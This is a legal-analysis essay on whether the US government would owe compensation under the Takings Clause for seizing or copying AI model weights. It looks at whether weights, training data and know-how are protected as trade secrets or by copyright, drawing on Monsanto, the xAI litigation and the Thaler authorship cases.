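# Are AI model weights private property under the Takings Clause?

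## What counts as private property, and why trade secrets do

The Takings Clause is the last phrase of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". It requires the government to pay for property it takes, but does not stop it from taking. A farmer who loses a strip of land to a highway, for example, receives the land's market value. The power to take is not limited to land. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) counts copyrights, patents and corporate stock among the things that federal, state and local governments can seize. The Fourteenth Amendment extends the duty to pay to the states.

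If the trained weights of an AI model are not "private property", the government can seize or copy them and owe the developer nothing under the Takings Clause. Even if they are, the developer must still show that the government "took" them, which may be harder. Feldman (2023), writing about patents, complains that scholars have largely neglected the meaning of "private property" compared with "public use" and "just compensation".

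The question has become practical. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers. A post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), replied that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is confiscation, even if Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Porcaro describes a cheaper route, in which the government could seize only the two special shares that control Anthropic and, because those shares carry no claim to the company's economic value, argue that it owes far less than the company is worth. Both schemes target stock, which is undoubtedly property. But a government that wanted only the technology could take the weights, and whether those are property is less obvious. Milder measures, such as restricting a model's release,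 raise the same issue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that the government may owe compensation for development costs if it imposes such a restriction, but leaves the takings analysis to others.

### The device, the file, the information and the right

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. People choose the training data and method, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that the training process sets the specific values, which counts against copyright in the weights. Training data is the text, code, images and other material used to train the model. Know-how is a developer's practical knowledge of how to build and train a model, such as how to clean the data, which training recipe to follow and which experiments failed.

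The weights are the easiest of these to take. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on licensing for frontier AI, describes them as stored in what is essentially a single computer file. Whoever obtains that file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This is because, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), the weights embody the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that went into making them.

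Suppose federal agents enter a data centre to get a model's weights. If they took the storage drives, which are ordinary goods that the developer owns, the government would owe the price of used hardware for the drives alone. If they took the only copy of the weights file, the developer would have nothing to run. Most likely, they would copy the file and leave. The developer would still have the drives, the file and the information in it. Its only loss would be in its legal right to exclude others from using that information.

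The government owes a developer compensation for copied weights only if a right to exclude others from information can be property by itself, without a physical object. The price of the hardware doesn't matter, and in most cases neither does possession of the file.

### How a takings claim works

A per se taking is a government act that counts as a taking without any weighing of factors. The plainest example is outright appropriation, however small the amount taken. The Volokh Conspiracy cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking because a New York building owner had to give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. A regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property is also a per se taking.

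Courts assess anything short of that under the Penn Central test, named after a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the regulation's economic impact, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains the last factor as how closely the measure resembles a classic use of eminent domain, and admits that its meaning is often mysterious.

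Information doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, discusses a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Hattingh observes that if such a law forced the disclosure of a trade secret, it would destroy the secret without transferring it to anyone, whereas in the classic per se case the government ends up holding what the owner lost. Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over a trade secret, although Musser records that one federal appeals judge accepted the "total wipeout" version of the argument in a case about tobacco recipes. A seizure of weights for the government's own use would look more like the classic case than a disclosure law does, because the government would gain something it could run.

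A company that claims the United States has taken its property normally sues for money under the Tucker Act, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear claims founded on the Constitution. The company normally cannot stop the taking. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide data that is also the main authority on whether secrets are property, confirmed that the government need not pay before it takes. If the law authorises the taking and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, a court will not issue an injunction. This is a serious limit for an AI developer, because the government could hold the weights for years before a judge decided what they were worth. To block the seizure, the developer would need a different argument, such as that the president had acted without approval from Congress. Porcaro expects shareholders to make that argument if the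 government ever seized a company.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it and submit test data to support the application. The trial court found that a company typically spent $5 million to $15 million a year for several years on one candidate pesticide, that development took between 14 and 22 years, and that the average company screened 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market. Monsanto, a chemical company based in Missouri, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave to the government. It also used the data to develop other products, and it kept the data under strict security because competitors would have valued them too.

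In 1978 Congress let EPA consider such data from one company when it judged a competitor's application. The company that had done the tests got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For other data submitted after 1969, competitors had to offer payment during the first fifteen years, with binding arbitration if the two sides could not agree on a price. After that, competitors could use the data for free. Congress also opened most health and safety data to the public, but kept manufacturing processes and some ingredient details confidential in all but exceptional cases.

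Monsanto sued, arguing that both provisions took its property. The federal trial court in Missouri agreed and barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from applying them. EPA's *Brief for the appellant* (1983) pointed out that every other court to consider the question had upheld the statute.

Model weights are fairly similar to Monsanto's data, which cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to reuse, and would save years of work for a competitor who could rely on them. But Monsanto handed over its data in exchange for permission to sell, and a developer keeping weights on its own servers has made no such bargain.

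### The argument for property

EPA had conceded that Monsanto held "certain property rights" in the data. The Supreme Court thought the concession too unclear to rely on, so it decided the question for itself.

It started from the rule that the Constitution protects property interests but does not create them. Whether those interests exist, and how far they extend, depends on "an independent source such as state law". Here the source was Missouri law. Missouri courts treated trade secrets as property and used the definition in the Restatement of Torts, an influential 1939 summary of American case law, which covers any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it. Both sides agreed that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to such secrets.

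The Court then looked at how other areas of law treat trade secrets. An owner can assign a trade secret, a trust can hold one, and when an owner goes bankrupt, the secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee with the other assets. Congress had also referred to companies' "legal ownership" of their data in the reports behind the 1978 amendments, though the Court said in a footnote that its conclusion did not depend on this. The Court also cited John Locke and William Blackstone for the older idea that property includes the products of a person's "labour and invention".

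The Court held that a trade secret can be property even though it is intangible. It had already held that the clause protects valid contracts and liens, which are a creditor's claims on someone else's property. In a 1945 case involving General Motors, it had read "property" to mean the group of rights a person holds in relation to a thing, such as the rights to possess, use and dispose of it, rather than the thing itself. Trade secrets fit that definition. All eight justices who took part joined this section of the opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented only over what Monsanto could have expected from the government before 1972.

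The holding depends mainly on Missouri law. The comparison with liens and contracts shows that an intangible right can be property, and the points about trusts and bankruptcy make it seem natural to call trade secrets property, but neither would have helped Monsanto if Missouri had given it no right to begin with. The clause protects Monsanto's interest only "to the extent" that Missouri law recognises it as a trade secret. To win, a developer must therefore find some law outside the Constitution that already entitles it to exclude others from its weights, since showing that they are valuable or were expensive to train is not enough.

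### A right that disclosure destroys

Unlike ownership of land, a property right in a trade secret extends only as far as the owner's efforts to guard the secret. The Supreme Court has said that an owner who reveals the secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right. Information that is generally known in an industry cannot be a trade secret.

The same logic explains why Monsanto could complain at all. EPA had argued that the right to exclude was only one of Monsanto's property rights and that Monsanto kept the others, because it could still sell its pesticides, use the data to develop new ones and cite the tests in its advertising. The Court called this continued usefulness irrelevant. The right to exclude is central to the definition of a trade secret, and the secret's economic value lies in the advantage that exclusive access gives over competitors,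 which is lost once others may use the data. By that reasoning, a developer would lose its property if the government gave its weights to a competitor, even if the developer's own copy ran as well as before.

But tying the value to competition also narrows the right. The Court said in a footnote that if disclosure reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has no takings claim for the lost sales, because they result from customers learning what the product is. The same would seem to hold if a government published evidence of a model's dangerous behaviour. The case is harder if a government copied the weights and kept them to itself. The developer could no longer exclude everyone, but its position against competitors might not change. *Monsanto* does not settle that question, because EPA's use of the data helped other companies register their products even when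 the data stayed inside the agency.

### Can Congress simply override the right?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further and argued that there was nothing left to take, because the 1978 statute had pre-empted any rights Monsanto held under Missouri law. Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and EPA said the registration scheme had to treat all data alike, wherever a company was based.

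The Supreme Court answered that this argument "proves too much". If Congress could cancel a property right by passing a statute inconsistent with it, the Takings Clause would protect nothing that Congress chose to take. A government may not turn private property into public property just by declaring it public. Congress would probably want uniform national rules for frontier models too. It could write them, but the need for uniformity would not excuse it from paying for rights in weights that already existed. Congress can, however, announce its terms in advance. The Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after the 1978 rules were in force.

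EPA also argued that the data's value came from the government. Pesticide test results were worth money because companies needed them to get a licence that Congress had created. The agency compared Monsanto to the neighbours of Rock Creek Park in Washington, who had failed in 1932 to establish a property right in the park remaining a park. This argument is weak when applied to weights, because developers earn money from them by charging customers to use the model, and customers would pay with or without a federal licensing scheme.

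### The dispute over information as property

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also argued that trade secrets in general, not just pesticide data, are not property, an argument scholars still raise. It built on *Du Pont v. Masland* (1917), a dispute over revealing trade secrets during trial preparation, in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "the property may be denied but the confidence cannot be". Holmes started from the defendant's duty of good faith, which arose because he had learned the facts in confidence. EPA argued that trade secret law imposes duties on particular people, such as employees who promised silence, but gives the holder no property right against everyone else. It added that the Restatement itself denied that a trade secret was property, in the comment just before the definition Monsanto relied on.

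This matters for weights because, if a trade secret is only a duty of good faith, a government that obtains the weights under a valid statute has broken no confidence and taken nothing, except perhaps some hardware. The Supreme Court replied in a footnote that Holmes had not denied that property existed, but had found the question irrelevant to the case before him. It added that he had himself written of trade secrets in property terms in a 1905 opinion. This is a fair reading of Holmes, but it does little to answer the good-faith theory. The stronger answer to EPA is that Missouri's courts called trade secrets property, regardless of what the Restatement's drafters thought.

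Samuelson (1989), in *Information as Property*, asked whether the ruling, together with *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), signalled a change of direction for intellectual property law. In *Carpenter*, the Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property for the purposes of fraud law. Bone argued in 1998 that there was no convincing justification for a separate law of trade secrets and that protection should rest mostly on contract. *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (Bone, 2014) reviewed sixteen years of replies and remained sceptical. Bone's proposal would give owners less protection. As the intellectual property blog Written Description (2018) explains, a contract binds only the people who signed it, while a trade secret owner can also sue a stranger who misappropriates the information, and can get an injunction as well as damages. Without trade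 secret law, an AI developer would hold enforceable promises from its staff and partners, but no general right to exclude others.

This kind of criticism weakens *Monsanto* less than it first appears to, because Bone asks whether trade secret law should exist, while the Takings Clause depends on whether it does. As long as the states keep that law in force, an owner has the independent source of law that the Court required. *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?* makes the related point that, whether or not trade secrets are property, justifying them requires looking at the particular bundle of rights involved.

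*The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) directly challenges the constitutional protection of trade secrets, which makes it the more serious challenge for takings law. Kapczynski argues that courts once understood trade secrecy as a matter of fair competition and commercial morality, and only later recast it as intellectual property with constitutional protection. The definition has also broadened. Uber and Lyft have claimed their drivers' names as trade secrets, and Google has claimed the water and energy use of a data centre. Drug companies have used the threat of a takings claim to block or weaken state laws on price transparency. Kapczynski draws on older Supreme Court decisions that put the public's right to know first, and argues that a government may make disclosure a condition of entering a market whenever the information helps explain the nature of the product. The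 Court in *Monsanto* itself quoted a similar 1919 decision about the ingredients of a table syrup. The principle would cover much of what regulators want to know about AI models, such as test results and the sources of training data. It fits the weights less well, because publishing them would reveal nearly everything about a model to competitors but almost nothing to ordinary customers.

By contrast, Epstein (2004), in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause*, holds that lawyers overestimate how unusual intellectual property is and underestimate its continuity with tangible property. Epstein criticises *Monsanto* because the courts rely on a distinction between physical and regulatory takings, which Epstein considers indefensible in any context, and then misapply it to secrets. The argument is part of a much larger programme. According to Brubaker (1999),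 in *Taking too many liberties?*, Epstein's 1985 book *Takings* treated the clause as a comprehensive statement of the proper relation between the individual and the state. Wenar (1997), in *The Concept of Property and the Takings Clause*, suggests that leading scholars, including Epstein, were pushed to extremes after lawyers redefined property as rights rather than tangible things. If every right is property, almost any regulation is a taking, because almost any regulation removes some right from somebody.

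One can defend property in information without going that far. In *Intellectual Property as Property*, Smith (2007) concedes the main economic objection: one person's use of information does not use it up, so keeping others out wastes more than it would with land. But Smith argues that developing information does use up resources, and that a right to exclude is a comparatively simple way to let the developer earn a return on them. This argument fits model weights unusually well, because any number of people could run the same file, but producing it took chips, electricity and engineers' time that could have gone to other uses.

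Courts have so far not taken up the scholars' dispute. The Supreme Court has not decided another trade-secret takings case since *Monsanto* in 1984, but Musser notes that it continues to cite the decision with approval. A lower court hearing a takings claim over model weights would have to accept that trade secrets can be property, so the parties would argue over whether the weights are trade secrets.

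## Whether weights, training data and know-how are trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information, including "methods, techniques, processes, procedures, programs, or codes". The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, applies almost the same test under its Uniform Trade Secrets Act, though its definition does not require that the information be hard to work out. Most other states have adopted a version of the same uniform act.

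A court hearing a takings claim over AI would probably look to these statutes, as the Supreme Court looked to Missouri law in *Monsanto*. The statutes are somewhat broader than the 1939 definition Missouri used, which generally required a business to use the information continuously. Potential value now counts too, so a developer can claim as a trade secret a training method it has tested but not yet used, or the results of an expensive experiment that failed.

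### Weights on guarded servers

Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers are the strongest case for trade secret protection. Their secrecy is valuable because a rival that obtained them would avoid the cost of training. Selling access to the model does not reveal the weights, because customers see only its answers and cannot realistically reconstruct the full set of weights from them. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, quotes the law professor Tabrez Ebrahim's view that AI inventions are "even more difficult to reverse engineer" than ordinary software.

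The owner of a trade secret need only take reasonable precautions to protect it. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court said these include telling employees that the trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. A developer that restricted and logged access to its weights should meet this standard, but one that let any employee copy them to a laptop might not.

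Courts also expect a plaintiff to identify its secret precisely. Weights largely meet this requirement because a developer can point to an exact file without knowing what any number in it does. This matters because AI industry leaders admit that they do not fully understand their own models, and John Villasenor, another law professor whom Beck Reed Riden cites, warns that a company cannot simply claim whatever its algorithm is doing as its secret.

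No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are trade secrets, but several cases have involved related technology. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction over self-driving source code that a former chief executive had allegedly copied for a new company. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. It would be odd for trade secret law to protect the code and machines used to produce a model but not the model's weights.

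### Training data and X.AI v. Bonta

A training dataset can be a trade secret even though much of what goes into it is public. A federal court in California held in 2006 that a novel combination of public information can qualify. The developer's secret would be which sources it chose, in what proportions, and how it cleaned them.

Elon Musk's company xAI has tested this theory in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, a suit against California's attorney general. Since 1 January 2026, a state law called AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's twelve topics from the judge's order. A developer must list the datasets' sources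 or owners, give the number and types of data points, and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. It must state whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also describe any cleaning, give the dates of collection and first use, and disclose any use of synthetic data.

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. Hattingh points out that it has no exemption for trade secrets. But it does not require developers to publish weights or source code, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

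xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire whatever they lacked. A developer training a model on law, for example, might gain an advantage from sites less obvious than the courts' own. As evidence of secrecy, xAI cited confidentiality agreements, storage locations known only to staff who need them, access that expires with a project, and simulated security breaches.

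The company first argued that the law was a per se taking. It cited *Monsanto* on the right to exclude and argued that a law that forces publication appropriates the property outright. It compared the law to the government action in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), where the Supreme Court found a taking because the action left certain lienholders with nothing.

xAI argued in the alternative that the law was a regulatory taking under the Penn Central test. It said it began investing in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and expected legal protection for its secrets. It argued that disclosure would destroy its competitive advantage, even though it could keep training on the data, and would mainly benefit competitors, since consumers judge a model by how well it works. California had offered no way to claim compensation, so xAI asked the court to block the law.

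Judge Jesus Bernal ruled against xAI on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI was "not likely to succeed on the merits of its Takings Clause claim" as pleaded. Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), xAI had acknowledged that AI companies' datasets overlap and not alleged that its own were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Federal courts in California require a plaintiff to separate its secret from general knowledge in the field.

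xAI's other arguments also fell short. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that it would win on the First Amendment, and found the record too thin to support its claim that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

The order therefore leaves the status of training data mostly open. xAI could describe its datasets in detail, under seal if necessary. It may have more trouble showing that a high-level summary would reveal the secret. Hattingh gives the example of a company with a new method of filtering data, which could disclose that it filters without revealing how. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries without suing. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI would probably have to explain why its own summary would harm it more. xAI posted a limited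 summary the day after it sued and maintained that this revealed no secrets.

xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in the lower court, and the law remains in force. On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California answers that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A state that demanded the weights would have much less room to make this argument, because it would be asking for the secret itself.

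### Know-how and the engineers who carry it

Know-how is the hardest of the three to claim as a trade secret. A written training recipe or a log of failed experiments can qualify, but the general skill that engineers develop on the job belongs to them, and they may take it to a competitor. The two are often hard to separate, because an engineer who has watched fifty training runs fail has learned both about one employer's experiments and about how to train models.

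California tends to favour the employee. In many states, an employer can argue that someone who moves to a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject that argument because, as Beck Reed Riden explains, it would turn an employment contract into a ban on working for competitors, which the state does not allow.

xAI ran into this problem when eight engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. One of them, Xuechen Li, allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another allegedly copied files that included a recording of a meeting about the company's plans. xAI sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", Lin wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims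 of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. Li never did work there. xAI had obtained a court order against Li, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June, this time without permission to file another. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

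These rulings were based on what OpenAI had done, so they are not evidence that xAI's code falls outside the definition of a trade secret. Lin acknowledged that xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees. But the rulings do suggest that a government could hire a developer's engineers and obtain much of its know-how without paying the developer. As long as the engineers brought their skill and left the company's recipes behind, the developer would probably have lost nothing that the law treats as its property.

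### When weights leak or the developer publishes them

Weights can also stop being a trade secret if thieves copy a guarded model and post it online. Theft alone does not end the secret, because if the thief keeps the file private, the weights remain unknown to almost everyone who could profit from them.

Posting weights online can end their trade secret protection. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an injunction against republishing code that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret, even if the first person to post it had obtained it improperly. The court said a posting might not destroy secrecy if it was so obscure or brief that the relevant people never learned of it. A developer that got its weights taken down within hours might therefore keep its trade secret. Once copies have spread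 widely, the developer can still sue the thief, but it has no trade secret left for the government to take. If a government agency caused the leak, though, the developer could argue that the leak itself was the taking.

A developer that releases an open-weight model deliberately gives up the secrecy of its weights, so a government that downloads the published file takes no trade secret. The training data and training methods may still be secret, since the weights do not fully reveal either. Any remaining control over the weights would have to come from the licence or copyright.

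### Distillation through paid access

The harder case is distillation, in which a competitor pays for access to a model whose weights stay on guarded servers, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. There are reasonable arguments both ways about whether trade secret law allows this.

The competitor would say it has only reverse-engineered a product. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as "improper means" of obtaining a secret. The Supreme Court took the same view of state law in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). Buying a model's answers and studying them resembles buying a machine and taking it apart. The developer sold those answers, so it can hardly claim they were secret from the customer.

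The developer would point to terms of service that forbid using the answers to train a competing model. If the competitor opened accounts under false names, the developer could also allege misrepresentation, which the Act does treat as an improper means of gaining access. It could also cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which involved a website that gave life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect enormous numbers of them could still be misappropriation of the site's database.

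The comparison with *Compulife* is imperfect because the defendants there obtained a copy of part of the database, whereas a competitor that distils a model has different weights that produce similar behaviour. It is therefore hard to identify the secret the competitor has acquired. The developer's claim for breach of contract looks stronger than its trade secret claim.

The original weights probably remain a trade secret whether or not distillation is legal, because distillation does not make them generally known. It may make them less valuable, though. If a competitor can imitate most of what the model does, keeping the weights secret gives the developer less of an advantage, and the government could argue that it owes less compensation for taking them. Secrecy would lose all its economic value only if the imitation were nearly perfect. The government could also buy access and distil the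 model itself. That might breach the terms of service, but a takings claim would be difficult.

### The objection that AI is built from everyone's work

Senator Sanders disputes the developers' moral claim to these assets. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", including books, songs, journalism and computer code that companies mostly used without permission or payment. He compares this knowledge to oil, whose revenues Norway and Alaska have put into public funds, and argues that the public should share in the wealth from a public resource. His bill to take half of the companies' stock followed on 18 June 2026. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than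 $1,000.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who writes for The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that this reasoning would justify confiscating almost anything. Houses, phones and refrigerators depend on knowledge that earlier generations built up, and so does Somin's own work on democratic theory, which draws on ancient Greece. AI companies add something new to what they inherit. If they used others' works illegally, Somin argues, the owners of those works should sue for damages, because seizing the companies would only transfer the illegal profit to the federal government.

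Sanders's objection is stronger for the source works than for the dataset or the weights, because a developer cannot turn a published novel into its own trade secret by training on it. But unless the novel's copyright has expired, it belongs to the author or publisher and is not a public resource like Alaska's oil. Any compensation for its misuse should go to its owner.

Whether the assembled dataset is a trade secret is a closer question. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted material that it obtained from others. That is a fair objection to any claim over the works themselves, but xAI says it wants to protect its selection, the quantities and the cleaning methods, which are its own contribution even if every item came from someone else.

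The objection is weakest for the weights. They depend on millions of people's writing, but also on the developer's computing power and engineering, and neither trade secret statute requires an owner to have made the secret entirely from its own material. Authors whose works a developer copied unlawfully may have claims against it, but those claims would not make the weights public property. Sanders may still be right that the public deserves a share of the wealth. Congress could provide one through an ordinary tax on AI companies' profits, which would avoid most of the takings problem.

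## Whether copyright or patent law protects weights

Unlike a trade secret, a copyright or a patent survives publication, so if either covered weights, the developer of an open-weight model would still have something for the government to take.

Copyright protects an original work of human authorship fixed in a medium such as paper or a hard drive. The work needs only a little creativity, though in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court found too little in a telephone directory. Copyright does not extend to methods or systems, so an accountant who writes a book about a new way of keeping accounts can stop others from copying the book, but not from using the method.

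The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that weights are fixed in a medium, because they are lists of numbers that stay the same unless someone trains the model further. Copyright also requires authorship, which is harder to establish for weights.

### The human authorship requirement

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Training software runs examples through the model, measures how far its answers are from the expected ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, without anyone deciding what any particular weight should be.

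In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. They start from the Copyright Office's position that someone who asks an AI model for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style is not the poem's author, because the model determines its words, rhymes and structure. The Office compares such a person to a customer giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's influence over its model's weights is at least as indirect as the prompter's influence over the poem. A developer can push a model towards a political viewpoint by choosing suitable data, for example, but the training process still determines the value of each weight.

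They also argue that weights are functional. Courts do not extend copyright to the purely functional parts of software, and weights exist to turn inputs into outputs. This objection would apply even if a court accepted the engineers as authors.

The leading case on human authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because many of its provisions make sense only for people. For example, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a surviving spouse or children.

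On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

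*Thaler* does limited harm to developers' copyright claims, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human wrote the work. A developer would instead name its engineers as authors and call the training software their tool. The D.C. Circuit said that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI, and it quoted a federal commission that in 1978 compared computers to cameras and typewriters. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court did not decide that question because he had raised it too late.

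A developer's best argument is probably that weights are like a photograph, since a photographer doesn't choose each dot either. But the photographer's choices of framing, light and moment are visible in the picture. Engineers choose data and settings to make the model perform well, and nobody can read those choices in the weights. Weights would probably fail the test the Copyright Office adopted for AI outputs in January 2025, when it concluded that copyright covers them only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*).

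### The arguments for copyright in weights

Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. A program called a compiler produces object code by translating the source code that programmers write. A federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code is infringement. Anyone who downloads a model's weights likewise copies the whole file.

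Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote. Weights have no human-written original. Engineers write the training code, but it describes how to train a model, and the same code would produce a different model from different data.

A developer could also rely on the Copyright Act's definition of a computer program, which is a set of "statements or instructions" used directly or indirectly in a computer to bring about a certain result. Weights arguably fit, since they determine what the computer does with each input, and Henderson and Lemley describe them as, in effect, the procedure that makes up a model's functionality. But copyright doesn't protect procedures. A program also needs an author, so even if weights met the definition, the developer would still have to show that a person created them.

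The remaining argument treats the weights as a compilation. A person can hold copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of other people's material, and a developer selects its training data and settings. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most datasets are creative enough. Developers largely use automated tools to collect and filter the data, and many begin with Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Taking everything online is not a creative selection. At most, the copyright would cover deliberate, individual decisions about what to keep.

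A developer that picked its training data by hand would have a stronger copyright claim, but the copyright would cover the dataset, not the weights. Training does not preserve the selection in the weights in any recognisable form, because one example may change the model a great deal and another hardly at all. The weights would count as a derivative work, meaning a new version of an existing work, only if they were substantially similar to the dataset. The choice of training settings does not support a stronger claim, since settings such as the number of training steps are part of a method, which copyright does not protect.

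Weights can contain copyrighted material. The U.S. Copyright Office describes an image model that, given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait in its training data. The Office reasons that the portrait must exist in some form in the weights. A developer could therefore write its own text, train the model to memorise it, and claim copyright in that part of the file. Henderson and Lemley think no developer is likely to try, because authors suing AI companies use the same theory to argue that the models are illegal.

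Authors and artists who claim that a model itself infringes their copyright have had mixed results. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a federal judge called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models as infringing versions of the plaintiffs' books, though the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could reproduce them. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge let a claim proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that copies of their work remained inside the model. If the second view prevails, a government that copied a model's weights might face a claim from a novelist whose book the model had memorised, even if the developer had no copyright claim.

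No US court appears to have ruled on whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. In Part 3, the Copyright Office discusses whether weights infringe other people's rights. Meta's licence for Llama 3, an open-weight model, refers to "Meta's ownership of Llama Materials", but a company cannot create a copyright by asserting one in a licence. Under current law, a developer that claimed copyright in its weights would probably lose.

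A developer probably owns the copyright in the code it wrote to run its model. That copyright would be little help in a dispute over the weights, because such code is fairly simple and other software can usually load the same weights file.

### Copying the weights and taking the copyright

If a court did recognise copyright in weights, open-weight developers would benefit most, because they could enforce their licence conditions against anyone who copied the file. Copyright in work that employees create lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and Henderson and Lemley point out that people often re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing, so later users may never have agreed to the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override contract terms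 that try to recreate copyright where none exists.

A copyright in weights would support a claim against the government only if the government exceeded the licence. An agency that downloaded an open-weight model and used it as the licence allowed would owe nothing.

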